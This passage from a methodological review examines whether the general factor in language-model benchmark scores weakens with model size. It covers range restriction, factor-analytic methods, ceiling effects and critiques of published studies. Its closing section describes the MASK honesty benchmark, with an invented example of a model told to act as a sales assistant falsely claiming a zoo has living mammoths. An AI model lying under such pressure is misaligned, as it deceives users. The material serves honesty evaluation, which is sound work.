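| Standardized loading | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| First-component share | 86% | 64% |
| Participation ratio | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Every statistic in the basic procedure would suggest differentiation, though no test has changed its relation to the factor.

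Comparing frontier models with all the others creates the same problem. If ability is normally distributed, the top tenth of models has 17% of the full variance, while the other nine tenths have 71%. The four tests would correlate 0.42 in the top group and 0.75 in the rest. Splitting the models at the median instead would leave each half with 36% of the variance and a correlation of 0.61. But real leaderboards are rarely symmetrical, and the half with the longer tail will show higher correlations.

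Researchers could drop models from the more varied group until both groups have a similar spread on an outside measure of ability, much as Deary's team did with the Irish schoolchildren. They could also calculate how far the narrower spread alone should lower the correlations. Researchers who study university admissions face the same problem, because they have grades only for the applicants who got in. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses D. N. Lawley's correction to estimate the correlations among all applicants from those among the medical students admitted.

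Lawley's correction assumes that scores depend on the selection variables in the same linear way at every level, with the same amount of scatter. A study of differentiation cannot take this for granted because it is what the study is testing. But the assumption can serve as a null hypothesis. The analyst uses the full sample to predict the correlations in each group, then checks whether the observed correlations are lower than predicted.

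### Multi-group factor analysis

A stronger method fits one factor model to all the groups together. It works with covariances and not correlations, so it can separate a test's loading from the spread of ability in the group. With a single factor, the covariance between tests j and k in group g is

λ_jg × λ_kg × φ_g

where the λ terms are the unstandardized loadings and φ_g is the variance of the general factor in that group. For these numbers to be comparable, the analyst must standardize each benchmark once, over all the models, and not separately within each group.

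Robitzsch (2023), in *Estimating Local Structural Equation Models*, describes the usual way to impose measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to its factor in the same way in every group. The loadings and intercepts (the scores expected at a fixed level of the factor) must be equal across groups, while the factor's variance may differ. The analyst fits the model with and without these constraints and checks whether removing them improves the fit by more than chance would.

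Researchers normally add the constraints in order, first equal loadings, then equal intercepts, then equal unique variances. If equal loadings fit well, a unit of general ability has the same effect on a given test at every scale. If the intercepts differ, one group does better on some benchmark than its general ability predicts, as might happen if large models know more facts. Many researchers consider equal unique variances too strict for ordinary comparisons, but this constraint matters here because a growing unique variance lowers correlations even if every loading stays the same.

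Loadings and unique variances can also rise together. In *Variations in cognitive abilities across the life course*, the unstandardized loadings of two number tests were substantially higher in older adults, but so were the unique variances. The general factor's average share of test variance therefore rose only from 31% at age 16 to 37% at age 90.

Multi-group analysis cannot fully solve the range-restriction problem. In the narrow band above, the loadings were 0.9 and the factor variance was 0.25. A group with loadings of 0.45 and a factor variance of 1 would have the same covariances, because 0.9² × 0.25 and 0.45² × 1 both equal 0.2025. An analyst cannot tell from the battery's scores alone whether ability varies less or every test has become half as sensitive to it. The analysis needs an anchor, such as one test whose loading is assumed to be constant, and the result will be wrong if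 the anchor has weakened along with the other tests.

An outside measure of ability can help distinguish range restriction from a fall in loadings. If the models in the band vary half as much on this measure as the full population does, range restriction is the better explanation, but if they vary just as much, the loadings have probably fallen. Multi-group analysis is more reliable when only some loadings change, because a change in the spread of ability cannot produce that pattern.

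### Letting the loadings change continuously

Dividing models into groups discards information, and the results depend on where the cuts fall. It can also mislead when the relation between test scores and ability is curved. Tucker-Drob shows that if one smooth curve describes everyone, fitting separate straight lines to low and high scorers gives two different slopes, which looks like a failure of invariance.

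In local structural equation modeling, the analyst fits the factor model at a series of points along the scale variable instead of dividing the language models into fixed groups. Each fit gives the most weight to language models near that point. With the Gaussian weighting that Robitzsch describes, a language model at distance d from the point has a weight of exp(−(d/b)²/2), where b is the bandwidth. A standard choice for b is 1.1 × N^(−1/5) times the standard deviation of the scale variable.

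For 400 language models whose parameter counts, as base-10 logarithms, have a standard deviation of 0.7, the bandwidth is 0.23. In the estimate at 10 billion parameters, a model with 17 billion has a weight of about 0.6, and one with 100 billion has practically none. If the logarithms are normally distributed, only about 100 of the 400 models lie within one bandwidth of the middle, and far fewer do near either end. The curve of loadings is therefore least reliable for the smallest and largest models, which is unfortunate because the largest are usually the most interesting. Robitzsch has implemented the method in sirt, a free R package that can hold some of the factor model's parameters constant while others vary.

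The alternative is to specify how the loadings change, as moderated nonlinear factor analysis does. *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning* explains that this method lets intercepts, loadings, factor means and factor variances all depend on continuous variables. It needs less data than local modeling if the specified shape of the change is right, but can mislead if that shape is wrong.

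Tucker-Drob's equations for age and ability in people carry over directly, with log scale s in place of age:

x_ij = ν_j + α_j s_i + κ_j s_i² + λ_j g_i + β_j g_i² + γ_j s_i g_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is the score of language model i on test j, ν_j is the intercept, and α_j and κ_j describe how the average score changes with scale. The loading of test j at a given point is the slope of the score with respect to g:

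loading = λ_j + 2β_j g + γ_j s

A negative β means the loading falls as ability rises, which is ability differentiation. A negative γ means the loading falls as scale rises. Positive values mean the opposite. If λ is 0.8, β is −0.05 and γ is −0.10 per tenfold increase in parameters, the loading is 0.8 for an average model at the reference size. It is 0.7 for an average model ten times as large, and 0.6 for a model of that larger size whose g is one standard deviation above the mean.

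The terms for average scores have to stay in the equation, so that benchmark scores rising together with size are not mistaken for a stronger relation between the benchmarks. With these terms included, g measures how good a model is for its size, because α and κ already absorb the average effect of size. To test whether more capable models have weaker loadings regardless of size, the analyst has to leave out all the terms that contain s.

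A negative coefficient on one benchmark is weak evidence. In *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2017) used Tucker-Drob's model in eight studies of people aged 4 to 85. They stress that the effect should appear in several abilities. Tucker-Drob lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 because he was testing many coefficients.

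Testing the squared term, β, takes far more data than testing the scale term, γ. In the power analysis that Bardach and colleagues cite, the minimum sample is 250 people for age differentiation and 1,450 for ability differentiation. If those figures carry over roughly to language models, a large public leaderboard could support a test of γ, but few could support a test of β. The equation also assumes that the variance of g is the same at every scale, so if large models are merely more alike in g, all the γ coefficients will be negative. Estimates of β usually also assume that g is normally distributed.

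### Ceilings and guessing

Ceilings produce false differentiation when the stronger models score near the top of a benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks have 100 questions each and measure exactly the same ability, so a model's two scores differ only by the luck of which questions appear. Among models whose true accuracy averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two scores correlate at about 0.81. Among models averaging 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, luck accounts for more than half the variance in scores, and the correlation falls to about 0.46.

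Guessing causes the reverse error. If the weakest models' true accuracy on four-option questions averages 27%, barely above chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the two benchmarks correlate only about 0.17. The general factor then appears to strengthen with scale, which could hide a real decline. If a battery includes both easy and hard benchmarks, the largest models can score near the maximum on the easy ones while the smallest score near chance on the hard ones, so that the correlations peak among mid-sized models.

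Item-level models, also called item response models, address part of the problem because they work from each question's result instead of a total score. A common version has the S-shaped curve that Kearns fitted to model size, with ability θ in place of log size:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak from strong models, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Moving from 95% to 98% correct can then represent as large a gain in ability as moving from 50% to 73%, depending on the questions. In Tucker-Drob's simulations, a simpler item-level model with only a difficulty parameter removed the false curves that easy or hard question sets had produced in total scores. But no formula can recover differences between models that all answer everything correctly.

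The tests have to suit each group, as Fogarty and Stankov argued. In Bardach's data, every child first answered the same 18 mathematics questions, and the result determined whether they got an easy, medium or hard set next. Questions shared between sets put all the scores on a common scale. With a benchmark of thousands of questions, an analyst can do something similar by selecting questions that about half the models in each group answer correctly, while keeping the mix of topics the same and enough questions in common to link the groups. The analyst should choose the questions using one set of models and compute the correlations using another, or chance successes will influence the selection.

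### Skewed scores and the choice of grouping test

When scores are skewed, with a long tail on one side, the direction of the resulting bias depends on the cause of the skew and on the statistic. A ceiling compresses the top scores and leaves a long lower tail, which raises correlations among weak models relative to strong ones. Sorjonen and Melin report a less consistent pattern in real human test batteries. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013) found that comparisons of high and low groups favoured differentiation mainly when scores had a long upper tail, while loadings that changed with ability appeared in batteries with a long lower tail. An analyst therefore cannot correct for skew by assuming that it always biases results in the same direction.

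Including the grouping test in the battery lowers correlations, because splitting on that test directly restricts its range. Grouping by the average of all the tests is worse, because it creates the artificial negative correlations that Arden and Plomin avoided by splitting on a single test. The bias affects every group but is strongest in the narrowest one. It produces false differentiation if the narrowest group is the top one, and the reverse if it is the bottom one. Leaving the grouping test out of the battery removes the direct effect, but some range restriction remains because that test also measures general ability.

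### Benchmark replacement and near-copies

When a benchmark becomes too easy, leaderboards usually replace it with a harder one. Newer models are then scored on different tests from older ones, and any difference in factor structure may come from the tests. The direction of the bias depends on the replacement. A harder version of the same test spreads the strong models out again and raises the correlations between their scores, which can hide differentiation. A test of something more specialised, such as operating a desktop computer, may lower the correlations and create the appearance of differentiation.

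In Bardach's study, for example, the card-sorting task would have been too easy from second grade on, so the researchers switched to a computerised version that scored speed as well as accuracy. Between first and second grade, the task's general loading rose from 0.45 to 0.54 and its specific loading from 0.11 to 0.39. The children were also a year older, so we can't tell how much of these increases came from development rather than the new version. Analysts can avoid this problem by keeping only benchmarks that every group of models has taken. Running the old and new benchmarks on the same models would also show how much the replacement alone changes the results.

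Near-copies of a model can raise or lower the correlation between abilities, depending on that model's strengths. Suppose 40 independent models have a correlation of 0.6 between programming and general knowledge. Adding ten copies of a model that is two standard deviations above average on both raises the correlation to 0.78. Adding ten copies of a model that is two standard deviations above average in programming and two below in knowledge instead lowers it to −0.11. If copies of this second kind are in the large-model group, the data will show strong differentiation that comes from a single model.

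### Running the same analysis on simulated scores

Because these biases differ in direction and can occur together, the most reliable check is to simulate data whose structure does not change and analyse them in the same way as the real scores. The analyst first fits one factor model with constant loadings to the whole table. The analyst then gives each simulated language model an ability in line with its real counterpart's size and family, and generates its answers using the real number of questions, their difficulty and the chance of guessing. After deleting the scores that are missing from the real table, the analyst applies every later step of the analysis, from removing copies to forming groups. Repeating the simulation a thousand times shows how much apparent change the procedure produces by itself. The change in the real scores is evidence of differentiation only if it lies outside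 that range.

A second simulation should include a known amount of differentiation. If the analysis rarely detects it, a null result on the real scores is only weak evidence against differentiation.

Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) did a study of this kind on Spearman's law in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*. From ten tests taken by 11,335 military recruits, they chose two of verbal reasoning and two of memory. They then simulated datasets with similar correlations. One had real differentiation. Another had too many easy questions, and a third left out the highest-scoring people, but neither had any differentiation. The researchers also analysed the third after converting its scores to a normal distribution by rank. In each case they let the tests' loadings on two narrower factors, or the tests' unique variances, change with a general score.

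| Simulated data | Real differentiation | Coefficients for loadings | Coefficients for unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings fall with ability | yes | −0.018 to −0.031 | 0.028 to 0.039 |
| Too many easy questions | no | −0.018 to −0.046 | −0.100 to −0.112 |
| Highest scorers missing | no | −0.063 to −0.086 | −0.018 to −0.049 |
| Highest scorers missing, scores normalized | no | −0.050 to −0.062 | 0.044 to 0.052 |

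The loading coefficients are negative in every row, so their sign alone cannot show that differentiation is real. The unique variances are more informative because they grow with ability when differentiation is real but shrink when there are too many easy questions. If loadings fall while unique variances grow, that is therefore evidence against easy questions as the explanation.

But the last row has that combination too, with larger coefficients than the real effect. Normalizing scores to correct for skew, as Arden and Plomin did with their twins, created a convincing false result here. A leaderboard limited to open models resembles this dataset, because it leaves out the strongest commercial systems. Korneev and colleagues doubt that any analysis of total scores could distinguish the last row from the first. For the recruits, item-level scoring gave falling loadings and, on three of the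 four tests, shrinking unique variances, so it did not settle the matter either.

Simulations can also include disturbances, such as a failure to follow the answer format. When Sorjonen and Melin simulated a disturbance that lowered a few people's scores far below their true ability, data with no real differentiation met all of the modern criteria for differentiation 81% of the time. The analyst should therefore check the models' answers for formatting errors before relying on the statistics.

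### Measuring the generality of a single model

All the methods so far describe a population, so copies and selective samples can distort their results. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a measure that applies to a single agent, such as a person, an animal or a program. They call an agent general if it succeeds at all the tasks up to some level of difficulty, rather than solving some hard tasks while failing easy ones.

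The measure starts from a curve ψ(h), the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the agent gets right. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second integral, M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, gives more weight to success on harder tasks. Spread and generality follow from the two:

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and generality = 1/S

Suppose three hypothetical agents face tasks with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. The first solves everything below 5 and nothing above it. Its capability is 5, M is 12.5, and the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25 and the spread is 5, so its generality is 0.2. The third fails everything below 5 and solves everything above it, which raises the spread to 7.1 and lowers generality to 0.14. A normalized version of the measure scores these three cases 1,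 0 and −1.

In one of the tests, people and programs had to continue series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable, but less general than most of the 48 people. They solved some hard series that followed such progressions but missed easy ones that followed other patterns.

Since the measure gives each agent its own value, an analyst can plot generality against capability or scale. A negative correlation would mean that more capable agents are more uneven. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated this correlation for 13 combinations of agents, tasks and difficulty measures, including chess programs, orangutans and people solving mazes. Ten of the correlations were positive and three negative, ranging from −0.32 to 0.92. The researchers caution that the highest, for people, monkeys and neural networks recognising objects, may result from the experiment's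 narrow range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo's earlier *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* compared correlations between tasks in more and less able groups of programs and found no diminishing returns either. Both studies predate today's large language models.

Generality in this sense differs from the strength of a general factor. Among 496 people who solved 23 mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. The measure also detects uneven skill across subjects only when it shows up as failures on easy tasks. It could therefore stay constant while correlations between benchmarks fall, so it complements the factor methods but doesn't replace them.

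The measure's main weakness is that its results depend on how difficulty is defined. The researchers analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When they based difficulty on how many similar flowers belonged to a different species, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32. When they based it on how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation for the same programs was 0.11. For language models, difficulty could be the time a skilled person needs for a task, but people and models may find different tasks hard. Ranking questions by how many models fail them is easier, but the measure then depends on the population of models again, and near-copies of a model can distort it.

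## What comparisons across model sizes and generations have found

Three studies have compared the structure of benchmark scores between groups of language models, with differing results. Krakauer grouped models by release date and reports that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, then weakened. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, grouped models by parameter count and concluded that the rankings of larger models are more similar across benchmarks. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, sorted thousands of models by average score and found that scores became more one-dimensional as models improved, then less so among the highest-scoring models. None of the three studies settles the question, because all have serious problems in their analyses.

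### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models from seven organisations, released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. He divided the timeline into four periods by how developers were building models. The last begins in September 2024 with "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. His main comparison uses the 22 models with scores on MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (competition mathematics).

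| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First-component share | Second eigenvalue, published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 to Feb 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| Mar 2023 to Mar 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Apr to Sep 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Sep 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The published second eigenvalues are too large. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for four tests must add up to 4, so a second eigenvalue of 1.88 would account for 47% of the variance, which together with the first component's 64% makes 111%. The numbers fit a total of 4n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. Software produces this total when it standardizes scores by dividing by n but computes their variance by dividing by n − 1. The error inflates the eigenvalues by a half with three models and by a third with four.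 Krakauer's appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which confirms the correction.

Krakauer reports that a second factor has an eigenvalue above Kaiser's threshold of 1 in the first and last periods. After the correction, it passes only in the last period, which has too few models, four, for the result to be meaningful evidence of a second factor. Four models can produce at most three nonzero eigenvalues, so these average at least 1.33 however the tests are related. If the four tests were unrelated, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variance on average, and the second eigenvalue would be roughly 1.2. The observed values, 64% and 1.41, are close to these.

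The mean correlation in the last period is positive, but the period includes only four models, so the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis cannot be applied to this period and calls its two-factor structure a descriptive observation. The period therefore provides no usable evidence of a decline, although the paper's abstract includes its 64% figure.

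### Whether the general factor has weakened

The two middle periods are a better basis for Krakauer's claim. The first-component share fell from 92% to 80% between them on the four benchmarks. When GPQA, a test of expert-level science, is added as a fifth benchmark, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Parallel analysis keeps the first component in both periods, but Krakauer did not test whether the drop is larger than chance would produce. Correlations from so few models are also imprecise. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.53 to 0.98 with eight models, and the interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from −0.05 to 0.96 with seven.

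Krakauer argues that the 15-point fall on five benchmarks must be real because models released within six months of each other show almost no time trend. But only the later of the two periods lasted six months, and the earlier one lasted thirteen. He estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 points a year, or about 37 points over the earlier period and 17 over the later one. The earlier period also includes models of very different ability. On his general score, which runs from 0 to 100, Llama 2 70B Chat is at 0, the lowest in the sample, and GPT-4 is at 58.

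Range restriction could therefore explain the fall. If one factor produces the correlations, a correlation of 0.90 means the variance from the factor is nine times each test's unique variance, and a correlation of 0.73 means it is 2.7 times. If the unique variance stayed the same, a 45% narrower spread of ability in the later period would produce the whole fall. Ceiling effects may have contributed too. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and estimated that MMLU levels off at 94%, so the strongest models have little room to differ on it.

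Krakauer's other analyses do not show a collapse. When he added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This is weak evidence against a decline, because the old models stay in the sample and the growing range of ability keeps the correlations high. A change-point test on this sequence gave p = 0.004, but, as Krakauer notes, the test does not account for successive samples sharing all but one of their models.

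Adjusting for release date lowered the share from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on four. All the correlations stayed positive. The adjusted 77% matches the share for April to September 2024, which Krakauer takes as a sign that the field has settled at the lower level. However, the adjusted figure comes from all 19 models, including the seven from the period when the share was 92%, so it does not describe recent models specifically. Such figures are also very uncertain. When Zhu adjusted 96 model configurations for release date, the share fell by 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 32.7-point fall to a 5.3-point rise.

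Benchmarks are still strongly correlated in later data. In Zhu's July 2026 snapshot, the mean rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79, and every pair is positively correlated. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding and science scores for 34 leading models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. The coding test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to fix, and the science test was GPQA. The correlation was 0.72 (95% interval about 0.51 to 0.85). Among nine models that also had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the first component of the three sets of scores accounted for 82% of the variance.

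These samples mix models of different ages, so they cannot rule out a modest decline among models of similar ability. Such a decline could also easily appear where none exists. In Amin's data, the five best coding scores lie within 1.3 points of one another, so their ranking depends on differences of a few questions, while the same models' science scores span 9.1 points.

### A test on 4,576 models

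Sha and Zhao used Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores each model on six benchmarks. They sorted 4,576 models by average score, moved a window of 500 models up the ranking in steps of 200, and computed the participation ratio in each window. With six benchmarks, the ratio can range from 1 (a single dimension) to 6. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The rise at the top was far larger than sampling error would explain if the models are treated as independent (a difference of 1.08, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.35).

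The general factor appears to strengthen with ability over most of the range and weaken at the top. Sha and Zhao suggest that the best models differ more because their developers emphasised different things, such as reasoning or following instructions. But they sorted the models by the average of the same six scores they then analysed, which creates artificial negative correlations between the scores and leaves little variation in general ability within a narrow window.

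The windows also differ in width. If average scores are normally distributed, those of the top 500 models vary about five times as much as those of 500 models from the middle. Suppose the models differ in general ability and in one contrast, such as mathematics against instruction following, and that this structure is the same at every level. In the middle, only the contrast varies, so the participation ratio is close to 1. At either end both vary, which pushes the ratio towards 2. A constant structure can therefore produce the same fall and rise.

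Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis after giving every benchmark the same variance within each window, and the overall decline became steeper. They conclude that ceilings were not responsible and that stronger models' scores become more positively correlated, but neither conclusion follows. Rescaling a benchmark does not change its correlations with other benchmarks, so it cannot undo the effect of a ceiling or a narrow range on them. The participation ratio depends only on the squares of the correlations, so a strong negative correlation between two benchmarks lowers it just as much as an equally strong positive one.

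In their study of SWE-bench Verified, Sha and Zhao found that the participation ratio fell by 28% as coding agents improved from solving 25% of the tasks to solving 66%, which looks like the opposite of differentiation. As a better check, they then kept only the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than a fifth between early and late agents. The trend disappeared on those tasks, so tasks that had become too easy probably explain much of the fall.

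The available studies don't show that the general factor weakens with scale or over time. A collapse is unlikely, because the first component still captures 75% to 80% of the variance in broad samples from 2026. None of these studies would have detected a smaller decline of the size found in people.

### Whether new dimensions have appeared

Krakauer ran parallel analysis on seven combinations of models and benchmarks, and it kept one component every time. A second component came closest to being kept in a set of six benchmarks and nine models, where its eigenvalue was 1.49 and the threshold was 1.92. He also reports that the participation ratio on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models entered the sample. But the last window contains all 19 models, for which he gives a ratio of 1.23 elsewhere. His eigenvalues of 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 also give a ratio of about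 1.2, so the rise to 1.9 appears to be an error.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component from scores on the five benchmarks and correlates what remains. MATH and GPQA correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. He calls the first pair a reasoning group and the second an execution group. Correlations between the groups are mostly negative, down to −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability partly by sacrificing another.

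The negative correlations come mostly from the subtraction. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's five remainders to add up to about zero. If five variables have equal variances and always add up to zero, their correlations must average −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Krakauer's average of −0.24 is therefore close to what data with no trade-off between abilities would give.

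The pairing itself is more credible, because it also appears when he adjusts for release date without subtracting a component. With that adjustment, the correlation is 0.90 between GSM8K and HumanEval and 0.86 between MATH and GPQA, compared with 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA. This suggests a small second dimension, but differences in difficulty could also produce the pattern. Strong models score close to the maximum on GSM8K and HumanEval, the easier tests, while their scores still differ on MATH and GPQA.

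Sha and Zhao found a second dimension within SWE-bench Verified. They analysed which of its 500 tasks each of 134 agents solved (an agent is a language model plus software that lets it edit files and run programs). The first component has a correlation of 0.999 with the share of tasks solved. The second captures 7.3% of the variance and separates agents from before and after 2025 with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that it places a randomly chosen older and newer agent in the expected order 97% of the time. Because the second component is uncorrelated with the first, older and newer agents tend to solve different tasks even when they solve the same number.

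Sha and Zhao attribute this component to new ways of navigating a codebase. Better language models, better software around them, or training on similar tasks could each have the same effect, and the component alone isn't enough to identify the cause. It also reflects a difference between two generations of agents, which doesn't show that newer agents vary along more dimensions than older ones did. An analysis of the newer agents alone might not find this component.

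Differences between companies create another small dimension. Amin found that Google's models score an average of 5.5 points higher on science than the overall trend predicts from their coding scores, and Anthropic's score 6.9 points lower. This fits the second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness". But a model's settings can matter as much as which company made it. Running GPT-5.4 with more computing time per question changed this difference between actual and predicted science scores by 7.8 points, without any retraining.

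Current models probably differ on small dimensions beyond the general factor. No study has shown whether the number of these dimensions has grown, because none has run the same battery of tests on enough older and newer models and compared how many factors appear in each group. Adding a new benchmark, as Krakauer did with GPQA, can reveal a dimension that was already there.

### Whether tests have regrouped

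Zan and colleagues tested most directly whether abilities regroup as models get larger. They collected scores on 37 benchmarks, many in Chinese, and sorted the benchmarks into 11 kinds of human ability, such as understanding, summarization and mathematical reasoning. They computed the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks and clustered the benchmarks with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They did this separately for 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 30 models with 10 to 20 billion.

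Among the smaller models, tests in some of the human categories correlated strongly, with correlations of 0.86 between the two mathematics tests and 0.78 between the two programming tests. Tests in other categories did not all group together. The three summarization tests fell into three different clusters, and the knowledge tests formed two. One test of social common sense correlated only 0.20 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests.

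Among the larger models, the knowledge tests came together in one cluster, the tests of reading and understanding split up, and the largest cluster grew from 24 benchmarks to 34. Zan and colleagues conclude that performance on different benchmarks converges as models grow, which is the opposite of differentiation.

The largest cluster may not have grown as a share of the benchmarks. The paper reports 37 benchmarks in its summary but 52 in its account of the larger models. If the clustering covered 37 benchmarks both times, the cluster's share grew from 65% to 92%. If it covered 37 for the smaller models and 52 for the larger ones, the share was 65% in both groups.

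The other two changes are based on 30 models. With so few, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.45 to 0.85, and a single benchmark can easily switch clusters by chance. Zan and colleagues did not resample the models to check how stable the clusters were. The knowledge tests could also have clustered together only because larger models score further above chance on the harder ones. Kearns found factors that start to rise at different model sizes, which would also make tests join the main group one after another. Zan and colleagues had too few models above 20 billion parameters for a stable result, so their study does not cover the largest models.

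*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a much sharper change in the correlation between TruthfulQA, a test on popular misconceptions, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The correlation was −0.989 across eight models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and differ mainly in size. It was above 0.78 among Llama, Falcon and OPT models with more than 7 billion parameters.

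The change of sign could come from size, but the two groups also contain different model families with different training data, and their sizes overlap between 7 and 12 billion parameters. The first correlation also reflects how both scores change as models in one family get larger, while the second partly reflects differences between developers. A fair test would compare small and large models from the same set of families.

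Sha and Zhao give an example of how much a correlation can depend on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of reasoning over several pieces of information, correlated about 0.5. Among 188 well-known models with more detailed results, the correlation was −0.64, and adjusting for size barely changed it. Within this smaller group, it was −0.68 for models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones. An analyst who compared the smaller group with the full leaderboard would conclude that the two abilities no longer rose together, although only the sample had changed.

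By contrast, the rank correlation between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro was stable, at 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of models. It was lowest for models with at least 30 billion parameters, where a narrower range of ability would be expected to lower it somewhat.

Krakauer also describes a "great rotation" of the general factor, because the first eigenvector on five benchmarks turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample. The congruence coefficient between the two eigenvectors is the cosine of that angle, 0.994, which by the usual standard means the factor is the same before and after. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the eigenvector by 5.6 degrees, so the rotation reflects one unusual model in a small dataset more than a change in what general ability means.

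Krakauer reports one larger shift. After he removed each period's own first component, the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. With seven models in each period, a standard test of the difference gives p of about 0.04 for this pair alone. He compared ten pairs, and this change was the most striking, so it is weak evidence that the reasoning benchmarks no longer form a single group.

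How tests group into factors plausibly changes somewhat among small models, because they cannot yet do the harder tests. None of the studies shows that this regrouping continues among large models, and the most stable relation they report, between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, holds across model sizes.

### Public data that would allow a better test

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have divided thousands of models by parameter count and compared factor loadings between the groups while guarding against range restriction and ceiling effects. None appears to have tested differentiation among current frontier models either. Researchers could run the first test and part of the second on public data.

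The Open LLM Leaderboard is the best source of data for testing whether the factor structure changes with model size. Sha and Zhao obtained parameter counts for 3,502 of its models. Removing near-copies would shrink that number considerably. If a quarter remained, as in Ilić and Gignac's sample, three size groups would contain about 290 models each, almost enough to detect a correlation falling from 0.8 to 0.7. Answers to individual questions are available for most of these models, so an analyst could choose questions of suitable difficulty for each group. However, the leaderboard covers only open models, and additional factors would be hard to detect with only six benchmarks.

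*Signal and Noise* (2025) covers a broader set of tests, with scores for 465 models of 14 sizes on 30 benchmarks. That averages 33 models per size, so an analyst would have to combine neighbouring sizes. The researchers also released the models they trained, so others could run more tests on them to fill in missing scores instead of estimating them.

For frontier models, Zhu has released the code and the July 2026 snapshot, which contains scores for 409 configurations on nine benchmarks. An analyst could sort the configurations by one benchmark, divide them in half and compare the correlations among the other eight benchmarks between the halves. If the configurations were independent, this comparison, with about 204 in each half, could detect a fall in a correlation from 0.8 to roughly 0.68. Many are different settings of the same model, so the fall would have to be larger to be detected.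 Testing the models released since July would require a new snapshot with the same benchmarks, excluding those on which the best models score near the maximum.

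## Measuring honesty apart from knowledge

A test that only checks answers against the facts can't distinguish lies from sincere mistakes, and it misses lies that happen to be true. For example, a model might wrongly believe that a company made a loss last year but say under pressure that it made a profit. To detect such a lie, researchers have to compare what the model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead.

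### How the MASK benchmark works

MASK, which Ren and colleagues created at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, records what a model says under pressure and what it says when asked neutrally. It has 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are public. Each item has a proposition known to be true or false and a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Most items also have neutral questions to elicit what the model believes. Some pressure prompts ask for disinformation, or for the rest of a draft that already contains a falsehood. Others give the model a fact in confidence and encourage it to tell the user something different.

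Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking of models on the 500 private items, explains the belief check with the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. With an invented pressure prompt, the whole procedure would go like this:

1. **Belief.** The researchers ask the model the question three times in neutral terms. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions, such as whether woolly mammoths are extinct. If those answers fit too, the model has a belief, here that the zoo has no mammoths. Otherwise they record that it has none.
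2. **Statement.** The pressure prompt makes the model a sales assistant with a ticket target and asks it to describe the mammoth exhibit. The model writes that visitors can watch living mammoths.
3. **Honesty.** A second language model reads the replies and records "no" for the belief and "yes" for the statement. A program compares the two and counts a lie.
4. **Accuracy.** The program compares the belief with the facts. The model is accurate, because the zoo has no mammoths. Its statement to customers does not affect this score.

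If the model had praised the zoo's prehistoric displays without making clear whether any mammoth was alive, its reply would count as evasive.

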